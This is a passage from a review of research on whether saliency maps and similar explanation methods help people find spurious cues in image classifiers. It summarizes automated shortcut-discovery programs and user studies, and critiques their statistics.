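A model with a single input shows why. In the earlier example for Integrated Gradients, the output has levelled off at 1 by the time the input reaches 2, and the method gives the value 1 there. If another model's output rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1 only at an input of 2, the method again gives 1, because completeness requires it. Yet a small change in the input would alter only the second model's output. With many pixels, completeness fixes only the sum of their values, so a complete method can divide that sum in different ways. But if a model simply adds up a separate contribution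 from each pixel, linear methods such as Integrated Gradients have the same problem at every pixel.

The plain gradient, which is not complete, does distinguish the two models, but only in how they respond to very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature, recording the output and repeating. The edits that confirmed the horse tag followed the same logic. This can take many queries, but a computer can run them.

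The theorem concerns the worst case, so Integrated Gradients could still work well on many real networks. But in the paper's experiments with image models, the methods also performed close to chance. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that even very simple models can be hard to explain when several features are correlated, and argues for scoring groups of features rather than individual ones.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of cue: a coloured square, the type of background and a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks with an added penalty for maps that highlighted areas outside the clothing. The share of the map that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicted the class rose by at most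 1.6 points. Showing the networks the clothing without its background during training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A developer can therefore make a model's maps look right to a viewer while leaving most of the model's reliance on the cue in place.

### Programs that search for shortcuts

A map can contain a flaw that people can't see, so some researchers have a program search for flaws and ask people only to confirm what it finds. An early program sorted Lapuschkin and colleagues' maps and exposed the aeroplane padding. Another, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of segmentation on their planted cues, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

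Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the model's mistakes. Suppose a network has learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water behind them. It will tend to miss waterbirds pictured without water and to mistake landbirds pictured with water for waterbirds. The program breaks the network's activations into about ten recurring concepts, such as "bird feathers" or "open sea". For each mistake, it then computes the small change in the activations that would move the network towards the right answer, and records which concepts this change switches on or off. A concept's score is the average of how often the correction adds it to missed waterbirds and how often the correction removes it from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. If these rates are 70% and 50%, the score is 0.6. People then look at the image patches that activate the top-scoring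 concepts most strongly and decide what they show.

On Waterbirds, a standard set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the patches for concepts scoring above 0.55 were on average more than 80% background pixels. Suppressing the top concepts raised accuracy on the group of images the network classified worst by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is independent evidence that the network had used those concepts. The program did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender predicts blond hair, flagging concepts that corresponded only loosely to gender. False alarms are also possible, because the researchers' usual threshold is 0.55, and a test on coloured digits showed only that no concept in a clean network scored above 0.7. The program also works from the network's mistakes, so it has few examples to use when the cue predicts the class in almost every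 available image.

Other methods have had uneven success. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which confirms each suspected shortcut by editing images, scored a hit on two of five datasets under a strict rule and on four under a lenient one. In two of the datasets, it found the background cue but only part of the full answer. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) studies sound instead of images, but it used planted shortcuts and also tested clean models. Its program clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the models had learned and raised no false alarms. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts inside a vision transformer feed into one another. It presents spurious cues for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds, but a hit rate cannot be calculated from these two examples.

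Some of these programs require an auditor to supply part of the answer. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, group saliency maps by recurring pattern so that an auditor can inspect the groups with the most errors. The auditor must first name the attribute that might be causing problems, such as a patient's sex, and train a reference model on data balanced for it.

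People also have to decide whether a cue is spurious, which depends on the task, not the model. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a program that examined photographs of skin lesions and, without any hint, produced concepts such as "orange circular marker", but human labels determined which concepts to filter out. The markers were calibration patches, which appear with harmless lesions in this collection. Pasting a patch onto photographs of correctly classified malignant lesions made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of them before filtering, and still 59.9% after filtering and retraining.

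## Experiments that plant a flaw and ask people to find it

Researchers test what people conclude from visual explanations by planting a flaw in a model, showing the explanations to viewers who do not know about the flaw, and scoring their judgements. In Müller's review, saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI system than in tasks about the image, which gives some reason to expect viewers to do well.

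Depending on the experiment, viewers judge which of two cues the network relies on, whether the model is fit for sale, which features it uses, or which of two models is better. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023.

### Picture or caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one version of the training set, the caption always named the right class, so a network could learn to rely on the caption alone. In another version, every caption was a random word. The researchers then tested each trained network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture.

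Fifty online workers then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps from these two networks. Each worker judged only one network. For each class and method, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale. Workers gave the higher rating to the one that was more important to the model 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

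The maps misled people about the cab images. Both networks relied mainly on the picture of the cab. Yet workers thought the caption mattered more than the picture to the network trained with correct captions. They thought the two mattered equally to the network trained with random captions, even though random captions could not help it classify images. A likely cause is that saliency maps tend to highlight sharp edges, and printed letters have many of them.

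The 52% average also doesn't show that whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not. Someone with both maps would therefore have seen them disagree, with no way to tell which one to believe.

### Is the model ready to sell?

Practitioners have to decide whether a model is good enough to use, usually without a list of two candidate cues. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 quality testers to make this decision. The testers came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw four dog images at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map.

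The models were ResNet-50 networks trained to recognize ten dog breeds. For the spurious model, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training pictures, so Saint Bernards always appeared in front of a waterfall and pugs on a road. Another model learned from entirely random labels, a much cruder flaw than the 10% of flipped labels in the paper's computed tests. The table gives the median recommendation from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), with the mean in brackets where the paper reports it.

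| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

(The last row contains an error, because ratings that start at 1 cannot have a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are probably swapped.)

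Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that people did not firmly reject the spurious model, but people did rate it much lower than the normal model with some kinds of map. With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, its mean rating was 1.5 and 1.8 points lower, respectively, on a five-point scale. With Integrated Gradients, people rated it slightly higher than the normal model.

The maps may not fully explain this result. Every condition included them, so there was no output-only baseline, and the pictures could have raised suspicion because the spurious model's dogs stood on pasted-in backgrounds. But ratings did not fall among people who saw Integrated Gradients maps, as they should have if the pictures alone were enough, so the maps probably made some difference.

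Participants rejected the model trained on random labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may depend on the task, since people who cannot judge the predictions may have to rely on the explanation. For example, few people could tell from an X-ray whether a bone-age prediction was right.

### Telling people what to look for

In their later study, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) added a control group that saw predictions without explanations. They also told only some of their 200 participants about possible spurious cues. Participants again rated a dog-breed classifier.

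Besides SmoothGrad, the study included two explanations that are not saliency maps. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in the paper with the captions, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user must name and illustrate with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's error on a given test picture. If the top-ranked pictures all contain a hospital tag, the model may be relying on the tag.

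These are the median recommendations, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a condition the paper reports as statistically significant. For each model, the researchers compared each explanation's mean rating with the control group's.

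Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about the cues, and that only TCAV was effective for those who had. They judged effectiveness by whether people rejected the spurious model, and the only group with a median rating below the midpoint of 3 was the one that had been told about the cues and shown TCAV.

The maps did better when judged by whether people rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. Among people who had not been told about the flaw, those with SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious model a 3, while the control group gave both a 4. Someone who gave every normal model a 4 and every spurious model a 3 would distinguish them perfectly but never reject one. In signal detection theory, this person would have high sensitivity but too strict a criterion for rejecting models.

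The medians cannot show how high the sensitivity was. Suppose 100 people rate each model, and a rating of 3 or less counts as an alarm. The medians can be 3 and 4 if 51 people raise an alarm for the flawed model and 49 for the clean one, which gives a d′ of 0.05, or almost no sensitivity. They can also be 3 and 4 if the counts are 95 and 5, which gives a d′ of 3.3. The individual ratings would make it possible to estimate sensitivity, because each cut-off on the scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

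The results for influence functions show why the comparison needs the normal model. People who had not been told about the cues rated the spurious model significantly lower with influence functions than without any explanation. The same group rated the normal model just as low, so the explanations seem to have made people more suspicious in general. Without the normal model's ratings, readers could have taken the lower ratings as evidence that the explanations had exposed the flaw. SmoothGrad may have had some of the same effect. The SmoothGrad group's ratings of the normal model also differed significantly from the control group's, but both medians are 4, so the direction of the difference is unclear.

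Oddly, after hearing about possible cues, people in the control group, who saw no explanations, preferred the spurious model, with a median of 4 against 3 for the normal one, possibly because a spurious cue improves a model's predictions as long as the cue is present. In the 2020 paper, for example, the network that had learned the backgrounds classified 97% of birds and dogs correctly when they appeared on the matching backgrounds, while the normal network classified 94% correctly on ordinary pictures. Someone who judges by predictions alone may therefore favour the flawed model. Compared with this control group, the drop from 4 to 3 with SmoothGrad looks about as large as the drop from 3 to 2 with TCAV, the only one the paper counts as a success.

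The study is good evidence that many people will not reject a flawed model based on a SmoothGrad map, but weaker evidence that the maps gave them no information. The paper describes its participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

### Which features does the model use?

In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked whether each of five features was relevant to the model, rather than whether the model should be deployed. An answer of "relevant" is a hit if the feature is relevant and a false alarm if it is not.

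The researchers made their images with Two4Two, a program that generates two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Both have one pair of legs in a fixed, extended position. The other pair is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The legs usually identify the animal, except in a narrow middle range of positions, where the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They also made Peekies' blocks more cubic and Stretchies' rounder, but only where the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

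The researchers then changed one feature at a time to see which ones the trained network used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour, 3.9% for its shape and 2.6% for the background. Bending the animal flipped 3.6%, nearly as many as changing its shape, but in no consistent direction. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

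#### The output-only grid

The baseline showed only the network's inputs and outputs, as a grid of 50 pictures sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. An earlier paper on the dataset, *Two4Two* (2021), explains that many user studies demonstrate a method without comparing it to a baseline, and gives the work of Ribeiro and colleagues as an example.

A second group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to answer differently. The network was invertible, so it could turn its internal features back into a picture. It converts a picture x into features z = φ(x) and computes its score from them as

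f(x) = wᵀz + b

where w is a list of weights. Moving the features along w changes the score, and running the network backwards gives the new picture:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The number α sets the step size, and the score changes by α·wᵀw. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually from Peeky to Stretchy.

A third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network's activations, each illustrated by five pictures with the matching regions highlighted. This condition was the closest to a saliency map.

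The researchers recruited 240 people through an online platform and analysed the answers of 192. The table gives the percentage who judged each feature correctly.

| Feature | Output-only grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
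| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

#### More hits and more false alarms

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which 82.3% noticed, compared with 59.2% of those who used the grid. But they also led more people to think wrongly that the network used the background, with 21.0% (13 of 62) making this mistake, compared with 4.2% (3 of 71) of those who used the grid.

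With colour as the flaw and the background as the clean case, d′ is 1.96 for the grid and 1.73 for the counterfactuals. Pooling all five features reverses the order, with about 1.8 for the grid and 2.0 for the counterfactuals. With so few people, neither difference means much. Someone who looked only at the answers about the colour bias would have reported a clear success for counterfactuals.

People who wrongly thought the background was relevant had often noticed a real change in it. The researchers measured the counterfactual images with a second network and found that the background changed slightly, by 0.045 on a scale of about 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs and 0.440 for the animal's colour. In their written answers, 21 people mentioned the change in the background, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background was relevant. The images didn't show how large a change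 had to be to matter.

People who saw the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Pooled over the features, d′ is about −1, so people drew wrong conclusions from the pictures rather than simply guessing. Sixt and colleagues report that many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. That expectation could explain why they missed colour and shape, which occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal does not show which of its properties matters. The expectation explains less well why 81% called the background relevant.

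Saliency maps face the same difficulty with overlapping features. The researchers deliberately built the overlap into Two4Two to challenge methods that explain a prediction by highlighting regions. But they did not test saliency maps on people, so the result for concepts is only indirect evidence about saliency maps.

Participants' reasoning mattered too. Some expected every picture to fit a rule and decided that colour was irrelevant because blue animals appeared in both classes, and most of them missed the colour bias. Others looked for tendencies and coped better with exceptions. Spurious cues in real data are usually tendencies, so expecting a strict rule is probably a common mistake outside the laboratory too.

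#### How strong is the baseline?

The grid did well partly because the task suited it. The three relevant features were related to the class and the two irrelevant ones were not, so a person could get every answer right by noting which features differed between Peekies and Stretchies, without learning anything about the network. A harder test would include a feature that predicts the class but that the network ignores, like the watermark that Clark and colleagues found highlighted in networks for which it was useless. The grid would probably produce false alarms for such a feature, which a good explanation should avoid.

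The exclusions may also have favoured the counterfactuals. After data collection, two annotators removed people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task or had copied and pasted. They removed 9 of the 80 people in the grid condition, 18 of 80 with counterfactuals and 21 of 80 with concepts. If the harder displays caused some of the misunderstandings, the exclusions left more capable people in those groups.

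The same grid also gave different results in two studies. In the first, with 43 people, 48.8% found the colour bias and 86.0% judged the background correctly, compared with 59.2% and 95.8% in the main study. Differences of about ten points between groups of this size can evidently arise by chance.

### Which of two models is better?

When people choose between two models, their answers don't depend on how willing they are to reject a model. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, trained two small ResNet-18 networks to detect buses and trains. One was trained with correct labels. The other was trained on data in which every picture labelled as a bus or train showed a car, van or truck, so it became a car detector.

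Participants, all with some machine learning experience, studied 32 example pictures with both networks' predictions and confidence. They then answered 15 questions. In twelve of them, participants chose which network was more likely to classify a particular picture correctly, and in the other three they chose which one to install at a station if, for instance, false alarms were the main concern.

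Some participants saw maps only with the examples, while others also saw them with the questions. The researchers separated these conditions because a map can reveal an answer without helping people understand the model. For example, if a map always highlighted the upper half of a picture when the network detected a bird, people could read the prediction from the map without understanding how the network worked.

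The study also included an oracle map, which the researchers drew by rule to be as helpful as possible. If a network detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or some rectangular region if the image had no vehicle. If the network detected nothing, its map highlighted another object. Participants also saw the difference between the two networks' maps. According to the paper, this difference always indicated the right choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

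| Map | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 |

People without maps answered 67.8% correctly, and accuracy in none of the six conditions differed significantly from this. Even when a map pointed to the answer, people answered incorrectly about a quarter of the time.

#### What six people per group can show

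Im and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. They recruited 43 people, excluded one and split the rest across seven conditions, leaving about six in each. They acknowledge that they could not have detected very small improvements, but they could easily have missed large ones too.

The published margin of error for the group without maps, 9.7 percentage points, is what 90 independent answers would give (six people answering 15 questions each). But answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who misunderstands the two networks will get many questions wrong. The true margin is therefore wider. Even with 90 independent answers per group, a map would have had to raise accuracy from 68% to about 89% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the paper's strict significance threshold. The oracle map raised accuracy by only eight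 points.

People who saw SmoothGrad maps only with the examples got 80.0% of the questions right, while those who also saw them with the questions got 48.9%. The second group did worse than people who had no map, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083). The low score may reflect a few unlucky participants, but participants' written answers suggest that people with a map in front of them may have stopped using a simpler method that worked. Seven of the 18 people who saw any kind of map only with the examples mentioned comparing a new picture with similar examples, but only one of the 18 who had maps throughout did.

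In the oracle condition, nobody explained the drawing rules to the participants, who had to work them out from 32 examples. One participant concluded that the better network looked for long horizontal smears. The result could therefore mean that people cannot use even an ideal saliency map, or that they could use one after some instruction.

Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but this holds only for the oracle map. Five of the 12 people who saw that map mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw real saliency maps and 1 of the 6 who saw no maps.

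#### Predicting the effect of a blur

In a second task, the same participants saw a picture, the sound network's prediction for it, and a copy with a blurred rectangle covering 36% of it. They had to say whether the prediction would change for the blurred copy, which was presented as a question about bad weather or a worn camera. People without maps were right 56.9% of the time, and no map made a significant difference. The oracle map came closest, and people who had it throughout were right 68.1% of the time.

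The simple pattern to find was that blurring part of a picture did not make the network detect a bus or train if it had detected none in the original. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with real saliency maps and 4 of the 12 with oracle maps did. Even with such small groups, a difference as large as that between no maps and real maps would arise by chance only about once in 500 times. This is one comparison among several, but it suggests that maps can distract people from a pattern visible in the outputs.

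Noticing the pattern did not help people much either. Half of the pictures contained no bus or train. If the network classified most of those correctly, someone who applied the rule to them and guessed on the rest should have got about 75% right. But the group in which nearly everyone described the pattern scored 56.9%.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments also compare flawed models with a clean one. For *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025), Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained one face-recognition network on balanced synthetic faces and two on biased sets, in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people each compared layer-wise relevance propagation maps from these networks in 32 trials, more than twice as many judgements per person as in the bus and train experiment. The flaw is also hard to show in a saliency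 map, because it lies in which poses the network has seen for each group, not in an object that a map could highlight.

Other recent studies with people measure something other than detection. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic pictures that strongly activated a class and asked 100 online workers whether these resembled the regions highlighted in Grad-CAM heat maps. This tests whether two kinds of explanation agree, but they could agree and both miss a flaw. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious in six debugging sessions. They knew from the start to look for spurious concepts, which makes the task easier than an ordinary inspection.

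The highest success rates come from a study in which people could also intervene in the model. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants used attributions together with activation steering, which let them adjust components inside the model and watch the output change. Seven of the eight recognized that text in an image was misleading the model, and all eight recognized a gender bias in a second task. Both tasks contained a flaw, so the results don't show how often participants would report a flaw where there was none. The gender task always came second, after participants had practiced on the first.

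All eight participants corrected both failures, but one of them had not recognized the problem with the writing and found the correction on the fourth attempt by changing components and watching the results. The result is therefore better evidence that people can correct a model by experimenting on it than that they can read an explanation of it.

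## Experiments that ask people to predict what a model will do

A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict its output on a new image, including its mistakes. Researchers call this simulatability. For example, someone who knows that a classifier labels any animal on snow a wolf will expect it to mislabel a husky in a snowfield. To measure simulatability, researchers show people some images with the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and ask them to predict its output on other images. Each answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether a flaw is serious enough to reject the model. Im and colleagues' question about blurred pictures was a task of this kind, and other researchers have asked people to predict the responses of single units inside a network.

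### What a correct prediction shows

People can predict a model well without understanding it. If a classifier is right on 95% of images, a participant who labels every image correctly will predict 95% of its outputs. Researchers therefore often choose test images so that the model is right on only half of them, which should reduce this strategy's accuracy to 50%.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) found that this remedy is incomplete. The study used language models in place of human participants and had them predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items. In one condition, the language models were given a description of the task and the class names, but no information about how the classifier behaved. On several datasets they still predicted more than 70% of its outputs. Since only 50% of the outputs were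 correct, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Some items probably mislead any reader, and some images may mislead both people and networks. A score above 50% is therefore weak evidence that participants understand the model. An improvement over people who saw the same predictions without explanations is much better evidence.

Participants can also find a pattern in the outputs but be wrong about its cause. Someone who notices that a network labels bright pictures "wolf" will predict its outputs well on snow scenes, although the network may be responding to the snow. Only a test image that separates brightness from snow, such as a husky on a bright beach, would expose the mistake.

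Im and colleagues also accounted for the problem that an explanation shown with the test image can leak the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a program that writes explanations learns to produce a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase and colleagues, 2020) proposes a correction. An item counts as leaking if the participant (in that paper, another model) can predict the output from the explanation alone. The gain in accuracy from the explanations is computed separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and the two gains get equal weight:

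adjusted gain = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 100% on 80 leaking items and leaves it unchanged on the other 20. The raw gain is 32 percentage points and the adjusted gain is 20, so the adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

A simpler solution is to show explanations only while people are learning about the model and withhold them during the test, but this does not stop every leak. Poché and colleagues examined a test from *ConSim* (2025) that replaces class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that a language model cannot answer from general knowledge. They added a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, for example "surgeon". It revealed which label stood for which class, and it beat every real method of the same type even though no explanation appeared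 during the test. Image studies that use ordinary class names do not have this leak.

People may predict a model better and yet be worse at catching its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants using simple models that did not classify images. People predicted the model's outputs better when it had few inputs and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked made them worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

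### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 64 people with a technical background. They had adapted VGG16, a convolutional network, to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the test photograph. Participants earned a bonus of £0.50 for each correct answer.

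People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Showing the network's numerical class scores made no significant difference.

A score of 60.7% is lower than the 71% that anyone would have got by answering "yes" every time. "Yes" was the right prediction for ten of the 14 photographs, because the network detected the animal in ten, including four that did not contain it. It missed an animal that was there in the other four. Participants could have inferred this strategy from the examples, since the network had detected the animal in nine out of every 12.

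Participants seem to have based their predictions mainly on whether they could see the animal themselves. Across both groups, they expected the network to detect an animal in 79% of cases where it correctly found one, 63% where it missed one and 47% where there was none. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photographs.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 84% of these were features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties of the image, such as background and colour, so maps could make flaws involving these properties harder to notice. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map also doesn't show how much a feature matters, so a person who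 has noticed the legs still can't tell whether the network would detect a horse whose legs are hidden.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) report the main positive result for saliency maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 online workers for three experiments and analysed data from about 240 in each, after excluding those who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or simple attention checks. Most of this screening happened before people were assigned to a condition, so it is unlikely to have favoured one kind of map.

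In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images. The studied images stayed available during the test, but the test images had no saliency maps. Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. With the studied images, one group saw no maps, six each saw a different kind of saliency map, and one saw meaningless maps computed from the photograph without the network. Two of the six methods were occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the class score changes, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

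The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the group without maps.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Meaningless | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
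| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The paper reports a utility score, which is participants' accuracy with a map divided by their accuracy without one. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34.

#### The biased classifier

For the first experiment, with 242 participants, the researchers trained an Inception network on pictures like those of Ribeiro and colleagues, so that it relied on the background instead of the animal. The network correctly classified half of the images shown to participants. A participant who only recognized the animals would therefore score about 50%. Scoring above 80% would probably require noticing the background.

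People with Grad-CAM maps got about 17 of the 21 test images right, compared with 13 for people without maps. After the first five examples, their accuracy was already 78%, while the group without maps was at 56%. This is much better evidence than the original wolf experiment because separate groups saw the same predictions, so the difference cannot come from looking at the photographs a second time.

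The result still doesn't show how well people would detect such a flaw in practice. Every participant judged a flawed network, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. The instructions also asked people to work out what made the network choose one animal over the other, and the practice session taught them to use maps for this. Most importantly, the network misclassified about half of the examples. A husky on snow labeled "wolf" is a strong clue, and a map that highlights the snow makes it stronger. If every wolf in an auditor's collection stands on snow and every husky on grass, the auditor has no such errors to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show whether maps alone would reveal the flaw.

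#### Fine details

The second experiment, with 240 people, used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. It tested whether laypeople could learn the strategy of a network with no planted flaw. Maps improved participants' accuracy by roughly four to ten points. But the researchers did not balance correct and incorrect predictions, because they did not expect laypeople to know the leaves. Participants may therefore have used the maps to learn to tell the leaves apart, which would let them predict an accurate network well, whatever it relies on.

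The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves and among the most useful for leaves. The appendix of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* suggests that gradient maps break a large region such as a snowy background into scattered specks but suit fine features such as veins and leaf edges, while Grad-CAM's coarse patches suit large regions but not fine features. This explanation is plausible for the background, but the ranking for leaves is itself doubtful, since Integrated Gradients reached significance at 83.4% and Grad-CAM did not at 82.6%. If the explanation is right, an auditor would need to know whether a flaw is large or small before choosing the best method to find it.

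#### Where but not what

In the third experiment, 241 people predicted how a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet would label images of red foxes and kit foxes, two classes it often confused. The network was again right on half of the images. No explanation method helped people predict the labels, and Grad-CAM, which had worked best for huskies and wolves, had the lowest score.

Colin and colleagues argue that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights the ears of two foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their shape or something else.

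They first considered two other explanations. The fox maps might have been unfaithful, meaning that they highlighted pixels the network did not need. But their scores did not stand out on a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels, and some of the least useful maps in the other two experiments were among the most faithful. The maps might also have been too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map could be compressed as an image file, and it did not explain the failure either. The maps tended to help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and those regions looked very alike for the foxes.

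The correlation rests on only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways. There may also be no simple rule for a map to reveal. The rule "snow means wolf" accounts for most of the biased classifier's predictions, but a network that confuses two similar foxes may do so for a different reason each time.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) is meant to show what a network detects in an image, as well as where. It finds recurring patterns in the network's activations, illustrates each with sample image patches and maps where it occurs. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT pointed to "dirt", which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow. In the same three-part test, CRAFT brought a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios.

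### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found the opposite for errors caused by the background. They showed online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled, gave them the correct label for each, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of each photograph, made with three methods.

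Across two experiments with 150 workers, the maps lowered workers' accuracy from 81% to 73% in the first and from 73% to 63% in the second. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs with and without maps, and showed them to separate groups of workers. The researchers had also sorted the classifier's errors by apparent cause. In some, the classifier seemed to rely on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". The maps lowered accuracy on these errors from 59% to 41% in the second experiment. There were only 18 such photographs, but the first experiment showed a similar drop with different photographs.

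The task required little understanding of the classifier. The four other options were random ImageNet classes, so workers could often choose the label that best fitted the picture, and five maps may have distracted them. Workers also could not learn a rule, because each photograph involved a different mistake, whereas the same mistake recurred across examples in the husky and wolf experiment. Saliency maps may therefore be more useful for finding a systematic flaw than for explaining a single error.

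### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Müller sorted the 68 studies in the 2024 review by whether the task directed people's attention to the model or the image. Just over half used tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or reporting its biases. About 40% used tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird with the model's help, and the rest used both.

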